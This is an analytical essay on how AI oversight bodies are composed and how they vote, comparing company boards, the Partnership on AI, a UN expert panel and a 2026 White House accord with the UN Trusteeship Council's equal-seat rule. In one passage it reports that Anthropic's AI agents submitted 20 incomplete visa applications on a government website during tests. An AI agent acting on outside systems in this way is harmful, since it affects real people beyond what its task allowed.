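### Outsiders who elect a company's directors

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives outsiders a vote on who sits on its board through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic, the Trust has five members with no financial interest in the company, who can select and remove some of its directors through a special class of shares called Class T stock. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original schedule, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors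 at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones.

Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan's appointment to its enlarged board gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority. When Chris Liddell joined earlier, the company named five other directors: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. If none of those six had left before Narasimhan joined, the board had seven members, and the Trust had chosen at least four of them. Stockholders elect the rest.

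A majority of four directors out of seven is a stronger position than equal seats would give, because the four can pass a decision over the objections of the other three. That includes deciding who runs the company, since the board selects and oversees the chief executive.

But the trustees do not vote on the release of a model. They elect directors, who use their own judgement and have duties to the company that the trustees do not share. Trustees who disagreed with a director could advise the board or replace the director, which would probably take longer than a release decision allows. Their power is therefore better suited to changing a company's general direction than to stopping a particular model.

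The trustees also choose their own successors. Anthropic says they do so "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company can advise them but apparently cannot veto their choice. No government, competitor or customer has a formal role. In the design that Anthropic published in 2023, large enough majorities of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the consent of the trustees, who were chosen for having no financial stake in the company.

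### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct say over releases. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent board oversight committee. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members named were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

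None of the four came from OpenAI's management, but they sat on a committee of the company's board. They were therefore less independent than the non-administering members of the Council, who answered to governments with no part in running the territory under review. A committee member who wanted to go further than the company would accept had no separate institution to turn to.

The committee also depends on the company for information. OpenAI's leaders brief it on the safety evaluations of major models before release. Members could learn most of what they need to know from a good briefing, but the people giving it will often want to release the model.

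An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) describes the committee as able to halt a release it finds unsafe. OpenAI more cautiously said that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This leaves open what would happen if all four members wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not. It also suggests that a release goes ahead unless somebody acts to delay it, so a committee that could not agree would not delay it.

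Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only threats to humanity's survival. The report gives the example of a badly designed chatbot that harms people's mental health. This broad remit gives the committee more reasons to intervene, but also more for its four members to review.

### Equal seats at the Partnership on AI

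The closest AI equivalent to Article 86 is a rule of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies, civil society groups and universities founded in 2016. According to *Transparency and Governance*, the partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. The first board had six of each. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had a seat, and Google and DeepMind alternated in the sixth company seat.

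The Partnership may no longer require strict equality. About five years after its founding, it announced new bylaws in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. These guaranteed "a multistakeholder balance" between for-profit entities and public-benefit ones, which included public bodies and universities. A "balance" could mean something looser than equal numbers. The bylaws also opened the for-profit seats to companies other than the founders, and the board planned to grow to 18 members.

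In practice, companies and other organisations have held equal or nearly equal numbers of seats. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists 18 directors. Nine came from companies: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine came from universities, foundations, research institutes and similar bodies, if the BBC counts as a public organisation. According to Partnership on AI, in August 2025 a new director from DeepMind and another from IBM succeeded colleagues from those companies, and Christina Colclough, founder of the Why Not Lab, joined as William Covington of the University of Washington left. The balance stayed at nine to nine if the Partnership counted the Why Not Lab on the public-benefit side.

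The chair of Partnership on AI's board passed from a company to a public broadcaster in 2026, when Jatin Aythora of the BBC succeeded Jerremy Holland of Apple. Partnership on AI announced two vice-chairs with him, one from Capital One and one from the non-profit sector.

The split between companies and non-profits does not match the split between stewards and outsiders. Capital One is a bank, and its director has no obvious reason to defend the developers of frontier models. Only five of the nine companies on the list also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Google (DeepMind's parent), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that measure stewards had five of the eighteen seats, though a broader definition would include Apple and IBM, which also build AI models. The UN had a similar difficulty in deciding whether New Zealand's share in Nauru made it an administering state.

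The equal split of seats on the Partnership's board matters less than it appears to, because directors approve the overall research and strategy but do not determine the results of individual projects. The Partnership relies on this restriction, as well as the balance of seats, to prevent companies from dictating its findings or recommendations.

Funding also gives donors influence over the Partnership on AI. In 2025, companies provided 53 per cent of its revenue and philanthropic donors 47 per cent, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general donations, not payments for particular projects, to limit donors' influence over its agenda. This makes it harder for a company to buy a favourable study, but a large donor could still stop giving.

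The Partnership also does not include every major developer. The partners thanked in the same report include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Nvidia or xAI. Partners can disregard the Partnership's guidance, and its board has no power to delay a model's release.

### The UN's panel of individual experts

The United Nations chose individuals instead of governments or companies for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The idea for the panel came from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, a UN draft from June 2025, limits the compact's commitments to the non-military domain and pairs the panel with a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On the Trusteeship Council, by contrast, the same government delegates examined the evidence and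 negotiated over what to recommend.

On the Secretary-General's recommendation, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's panel on artificial intelligence on 12 February 2026. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve for three years in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The first term ends on 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

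The panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five of the UN's regional groups. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists universities, companies, civil society, government and international organisations among their backgrounds. Some members may therefore have first-hand knowledge of frontier development, but they do not sit on the panel as representatives of an employer. In this respect the panel is closer to the League's Permanent Mandates Commission than to the Trusteeship Council.

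The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), also reports an objection that the panel's mandate went too far. American companies build many of the most capable models, so American resistance affects the panel's prospects more than the country's single Assembly vote would suggest. Two of the panel's 40 members came from the United States, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. But the American government cannot instruct them as it instructed its delegates to the Trusteeship Council.

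The panel's main task is to write an annual report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It can advise governments, but this task gives it no right to inspect a company's unreleased models, so its assessments will depend heavily on what companies and independent researchers choose to publish. By contrast, administering states had to answer the Trusteeship Council's own questionnaire every year.

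### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
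2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

In these layers, only the auditor can come from entirely outside the company. But the auditor only assesses and reports, and the board committee is responsible for making sure the company fixes any problem. If the committee accepted a risk that the auditor thought serious, the accord would not let the auditor stop the model.

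The companies agreed to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. The government did not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so the companies hire their own auditors and have the main say over the standards. The audits may still have value, since companies also pay their own financial auditors. But financial auditors apply rules that the company did not write, which is a large part of why investors trust the results.

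Some companies already have directors who could serve on the board committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does similar work, and Anthropic has directors chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At other companies, the committee's independence will depend on how the board picks members.

Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An evaluator who works inside a company may notice problems that an auditor reading its reports would miss. But this access gives outsiders no say in whether the company releases a model, unless the company adds that.

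The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. The accord was the second voluntary scheme of the year. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the president had ordered a system in June for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, but companies could decline to take part.

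### What the companies agreed in December

On 3 December administration officials met the signatories, with SpaceX taking part in place of xAI, and set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
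| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they do not make the accord enforceable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still described it as nonbinding. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards, so the first auditors may start work without settled criteria. The commitment on the board committee is the weakest of the four, even though the committee is the part of the arrangement with authority to ensure that the company fixes what an auditor finds.

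The government could still add its own requirements. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy on AI. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said the public wanted the government to require companies to deal with any harms they caused. One option under consideration was mandatory incident reporting.

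Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. Officials could therefore put pressure on a company without sitting on any of its committees, but only once they knew that something had gone wrong. Mandatory reporting would entitle them to that information, but not to a vote on whether to release the next model. The task force had 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' own standards.

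## What the Council's record suggests for an AI oversight body

None of the main AI oversight bodies has both equal numbers of developers and outsiders and the power to stop a model's release. A hypothetical council with both features can illustrate what effect the Trusteeship Council's rules would have.

Suppose an AI oversight body has six stewards, which are companies that develop frontier models, and six outsiders. Each member has one vote and, as on the Trusteeship Council, a motion passes only if more members vote for it than against it. One steward wants to release a new model. All the stewards think the model is safe enough, and all the outsiders disagree.

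### What happens after a tie

With the same seats and opinions, a six-to-six split can allow or block a company's model release, depending on what the council votes on. Under an objection rule, the company can release its model unless the council votes to object. A tied motion to object fails, so the release goes ahead. Under an approval rule, the company has to wait until the council votes to approve. A tied motion to approve also fails, so the company can't release the model.

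The Trusteeship Council was closer to the objection rule, although its objections weren't binding.

In American electricity regulation, a legal default has decided the outcome of a tied vote. In 2021, a group of utilities in the south-eastern United States asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to accept a new system for trading electricity. The four commissioners split two to two on whether it was lawful. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2023), the proposal then took effect automatically because the commission had not acted within about sixty days of the utilities' final filing.

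A tie also favours the regulated party at the US Federal Election Commission. No political party can hold more than three of its six seats, and every ruling requires four votes, so a three–three vote leaves an accused campaign without a penalty. Adav Noti, a former general counsel of the commission, told Michigan Public (2025) that it often deadlocked and had done very little about campaign finance violations even at full strength. Noti now runs an organisation that wants stricter enforcement, so he is not neutral.

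Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy use the opposite default, since a company in these fields usually needs a licence or certificate before it can sell or operate its product. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that these fields had earned public trust because their makers had to answer for what they built. He did not discuss voting rules.

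The choice of default should depend on which mistake would be harder to correct. A company wrongly made to wait loses revenue, and its customers go without a useful product for a while. If it wrongly releases a model, it may be able to withdraw one that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make the model work) it has published for anyone to download. The case for a rule requiring approval is therefore strongest for irreversible releases.

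An approval rule also gives a company a reason to share evidence, since an outsider can withhold a yes vote until it produces its test results. Under an objection rule, a company may do better by saying little, because outsiders who know less will find it harder to persuade a steward to join them.

The approval rule has a serious drawback, though, because six outsiders could hold up a harmless model indefinitely or demand unrelated concessions in return for a vote. The council could limit this by requiring approval only for models above a set capability level, but its members would have to agree on that level and could tie on that too.

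### When the membership changes

The table shows how several changes would affect the vote. Except where it says otherwise, every member votes with its own side.

| Change | Vote to object | Result under objection rule | Vote to approve | Result under approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6–6 | Release | 6–6 | No release |
| One outsider is absent | 5–6 | Release | 6–5 | Release |
| One outsider depends on a steward and votes with the stewards | 5–7 | Release | 7–5 | Release |
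| One steward stops developing AI, keeps its seat and votes with the outsiders | 7–5 | No release | 5–7 | No release |
| Three new developers take seats before the council adds outsiders | 6–9 | Release | 9–6 | Release |
| The steward under review stands aside | 6–5 | No release | 5–6 | No release |

An absent outsider makes no difference under the objection rule, because the outsiders were already one vote short of a majority. Under the approval rule, the absence gives the stewards the majority they need. The council could prevent this by requiring seven votes, a majority of all twelve seats, however many members attend. The six stewards would then always need at least one outsider's vote.

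A fixed vote requirement can block decisions when seats stay empty. The Congressional Research Service notes that vacancies make it harder for the Federal Election Commission to find four votes, and that in 2025 the commission lost its policymaking quorum for the fourth time. In April 2026 its chair, Shana Broussard, was still asking for new commissioners, writing in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* that six would be best, "but we'll take four" (Broussard, 2026). If an AI council needed seven votes and had only six members left, it could not approve a safe model or object to a dangerous one.

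An outsider's dependence on a steward is harder to guard against than its absence. One of the outsiders might, for example, be a university laboratory whose research runs on free computing from a steward. If it abstained, the effect would be the same as an absence, and a seven-vote requirement would stop the stewards from benefiting. If it voted with the stewards, they would have the seven votes. The other five outsiders would then need one steward to change sides to restore the tie, and two to win a vote to object. A rule against financial ties would help, but it would also exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models.

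The steward under review could stand aside as a safeguard, but this would give the outsiders a 6–5 majority on every release, and companies might refuse to join on those terms. If one outsider also stood aside, the two sides would again be tied at 5–5.

### Developers that leave and developers that arrive

A company that stops developing AI but keeps its seat creates the same problem that France and Britain did on the Trusteeship Council. If it still votes with the stewards, perhaps because it owns shares in one of them, the vote stays at 6–6, but if it votes with the outsiders, they have a 7–5 majority.

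The council could restore equality by reducing the number of outsiders it appoints. Each departure removes one steward and adds one member to the other side, so two appointed outsiders have to leave:

| Companies that stop but keep their seats | Remaining stewards | Former stewards counted as outsiders | Appointed outsiders | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6–6 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5–5 |
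| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4–4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3–3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2–4 |

Equality becomes impossible after the fourth departure, but there is a worse problem by the third, when the sides are still equal but all three outsiders are former developers. Even after the first departure, the official 5–5 balance would become a 6–4 majority for the developers if the one that had left their side still voted with them.

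The simplest solution is to take away a company's seat when it stops developing frontier models. The council would then have five stewards and need only five outsiders. But a company that stopped for safety reasons would lose its vote over competitors that carried on. The members would also have to decide what counts as stopping.

New developers would be a more likely problem than departing ones. If three companies joined at once, one steward could vote with the outsiders and a release would still be approved 8–7. Restoring equality would take three more outsiders, bringing the council to eighteen members. In 1947 the General Assembly took about four months to fill the two seats created when the United States changed sides, and several companies might release models in that time.

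The council could avoid growing by giving nine stewards two-thirds of a vote each, for a total of six votes. The sides would again be equal, but the outsiders would lose a whole vote when one of them was absent, while the stewards would lose only two-thirds of one. Alternatively, nine companies could share six seats, but three of them would then be subject to decisions they couldn't vote on.

### Remedies and their costs

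A neutral chair with a casting vote would end every tie. But if the two sides voted as blocs, the chair alone would decide every contested release, and both sides would put most of their effort into choosing the chair. Something similar happened at the energy commission after its two–two votes. Moore (2021) reported for Bloomberg that a new commissioner had arrived with the tie-breaking vote and that observers expected him to weigh in on the south-eastern market. A casting vote also doesn't help when an outsider is absent or dependent, because the stewards then win without a tie.

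Requiring a majority on each side would deal better with outsiders who depend on the stewards. With all members present, an approval would need the votes of four of the six stewards and four of the six outsiders, so stewards who had one dependent outsider's vote would still have to persuade three more. But the requirement would also make the council's default harder to overturn, whichever default it has chosen. Three outsiders could block any release under an approval rule, and three stewards could block any objection under an objection rule, even if the other nine members supported it.

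A right of appeal to a wider body would resemble the route from the Trusteeship Council to the General Assembly. If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, part of a draft treaty on superintelligence, would let a conference of all parties elect a smaller executive council and consider compliance matters that the council reports. The wider body would need to control something developers want, such as permission to operate in its members' markets, just as the Assembly had leverage over France in Togoland because France wanted its consent.

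Appeals also take time. In 2016 the appeals court held that it could not review a deadlock at the energy commission, because a tie was not a decision. Congress changed the law in 2018 to allow such reviews and to require each commissioner to explain their position in writing. When opponents of the south-eastern market later asked the commission to reconsider, it rejected their requests as too late, using a method of calculating the deadline that it had never explained in an order. The court partly agreed with the opponents and sent the case back in July 2023, 21 months after the proposal had taken effect.

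An AI council would need to settle in advance when a tie counts as a decision and whether a company must wait for an appeal to be decided before going ahead. If the company doesn't have to wait, the appeal could come too late to matter, but if it does, outsiders could delay a rival company or a useful product simply by appealing. Requiring written reasons would be an improvement with far fewer drawbacks, since the wider body would at least learn what the members had disagreed about.

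The fourth remedy is to replace representatives with independent experts. The UN's scientific panel on AI shows that governments can agree on such a group more easily than on rules. InfoCom's *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that the General Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

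But experts may lack the evidence they need. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which proposes new global bodies, warned that a commission on frontier AI would face serious scientific difficulties because there was so little research on advanced systems. Changing who sits on the council would not solve that problem.

Experts' findings could also have no effect unless the rules say what follows from them. Under the 1994 agreement on deep-seabed mining, which the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library reproduces, a council of states can approve a mining plan even if its expert commission recommends against it. An AI council could make such an override difficult by requiring nine of twelve votes to release a model that the experts had rejected, so that the stewards would have to win over three outsiders. But unelected specialists would then decide most cases, including questions about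 acceptable risk that are not purely technical.

### Proposals for an AI trustee

*The Opportunity in the Storm* (Damodaran, 2025) comes closest to applying the trusteeship system to AI. Ramu Damodaran, a former UN official, proposes reviving the Trusteeship Council as a trustee for AI, which he regards as part of the global commons. He wants it to act on evidence from academic networks, work with public and private funders, and protect future generations. He also thinks no country should exempt itself from what the others agree to.

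Damodaran recognises that a council of governments would not be enough. He argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency was fairly easy to create because governments controlled atomic energy, but that an AI agency would need other participants. He quotes a UN official who compared the big technology companies to the permanent members of the Security Council.

That comparison raises the questions of how many seats the companies should have and whether they should keep them permanently, but Damodaran addresses neither. His proposal builds on Guterres's 2021 suggestion to open the Council to a wider range of participants. But Article 86 gives seats only to states, and today only to the five permanent members, so making companies full members would require amending the Charter.

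The plan is also not specific to AI. SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons* had already made almost the same five recommendations for climate change. Its generality may be an advantage if the aim is a general trustee for the future, but the plan leaves out problems such as who may inspect an unreleased model.

Objections to global AI bodies apply here too. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that a single agency is unlikely to handle the very different problems that AI raises, and would rather update existing UN institutions. Reviving the Trusteeship Council would technically do that, but a council responsible for all of AI would be as broad as the agency he opposes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to the tension between controlling AI and respecting every country's sovereignty. It favours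 private governance organisations, which can work across borders more easily than governments.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a different arrangement, in which a group of countries would jointly build AGI (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). It argues that this project would be more feasible than one led by the UN and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, but less legitimate and less likely to include China. An AI council would face a similar choice, since excluding a difficult country would make agreement easier but leave that country's models outside the council's control.

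Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) uses "trust" in a different sense. It proposes placing AI in purpose trusts, a form of ownership that would put public aims ahead of profit. These trusts would own the technology, whereas the Trusteeship Council never owned or ran a territory.

None of these writers discusses Article 86. Any lessons for AI from its equal seats are an inference from the Council's history, not an established position in the field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes scholars drawing mostly on other models, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

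### Where the analogy fails

The trusteeship system was meant to end, and the Council lost administering members as their territories became independent. AI development is expanding, so an AI council would more often have too many stewards than too few. It would also have no equivalent of independence, the point at which supervision of a territory could stop because its people governed themselves.

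The administering states on the Trusteeship Council were sovereign, and nobody could order them to follow its recommendations. AI companies have to obey the law of the country they operate in. An AI council could therefore have more power than the Trusteeship Council if the host government enforced its decisions, but it would have very little if that government was unwilling to. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Equal seats would do little for an international council while the main host government held that view.

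Companies also compete with one another more directly than the administering states did. Belgium gained little if the Council criticised French policy in Togoland, but an AI company could gain customers if the council delayed a competitor's model. If one rival voted with the outsiders, they would have a 7–5 majority to object. This could make the council stricter than its equal division of seats suggests, though not always for good reasons. On questions that affected all developers, such as the cost of testing, the stewards would have more reason to vote together.

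Speed is another difference. The Trusteeship Council could wait until its next meeting to repeat a tied vote, and it sent each territory a mission about every three years. An AI council might have only days to respond if a company found that a model already in use could help someone attack a power grid. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists the pace of AI development among the weaknesses of comparisons with nuclear institutions.

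One response would be to let any four members pause a release for ten days, after which the ordinary rule would apply. Four outsiders could then pause a release without a steward's support. But four stewards could also pause a competitor's release just before launch. And unless each model could be paused only once, any four members could block a release indefinitely.

Developers also hold most of the technical evidence. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) found that safety expertise and computing power were concentrated in a few companies, mostly American, and concluded that this limited what the UN could regulate. It also argued that no existing institution could simply serve as a template. Administering states had a similar advantage in evidence, but a visiting mission could talk to people in the territory and see its schools. An outsider can't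 learn much about an unreleased model without the company's permission, and may need its staff and computers to test it. A right to inspect models would therefore help the six outsiders more than a seventh vote cast without evidence.

### Who speaks for the public

The inhabitants of the trust territories could petition the Council and sometimes speak, but had no vote. The public would be in the same position under a council of companies, officials and experts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council in September that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted governments accountable to their people to shape those decisions.

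Governments are the obvious representatives, but the six outsiders could include only a few of them. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, as Guterres pointed out in November, but not a vote on any company's model. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that he also urged governments to set up a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with credible and independent oversight.

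The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, suggests giving the public a role inside the companies. Its *Shared Code* discusses options ranging from public input into how companies design their systems to shared ownership of the models. Public input resembles a petition, because the company can ignore it. Shared ownership could give people a vote, but somebody would have to decide which people, since a model trained in California can affect workers in Kenya.

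Suppose instead that two of the council's six outsider seats went to members of the public chosen by their fellow citizens. If the six stewards and the other four outsiders voted as opposing blocs, the public members could not change the result under an objection rule, because a motion to object would tie at 6–6 and fail even if both supported it. Under an approval rule they could decide the outcome, since a release would go ahead unless both voted against it. They would then be the members most worth lobbying, and probably those with the least technical help. They would need their own advisers and the same access to evidence as everyone else, or their votes could easily reflect whichever side had briefed them better.
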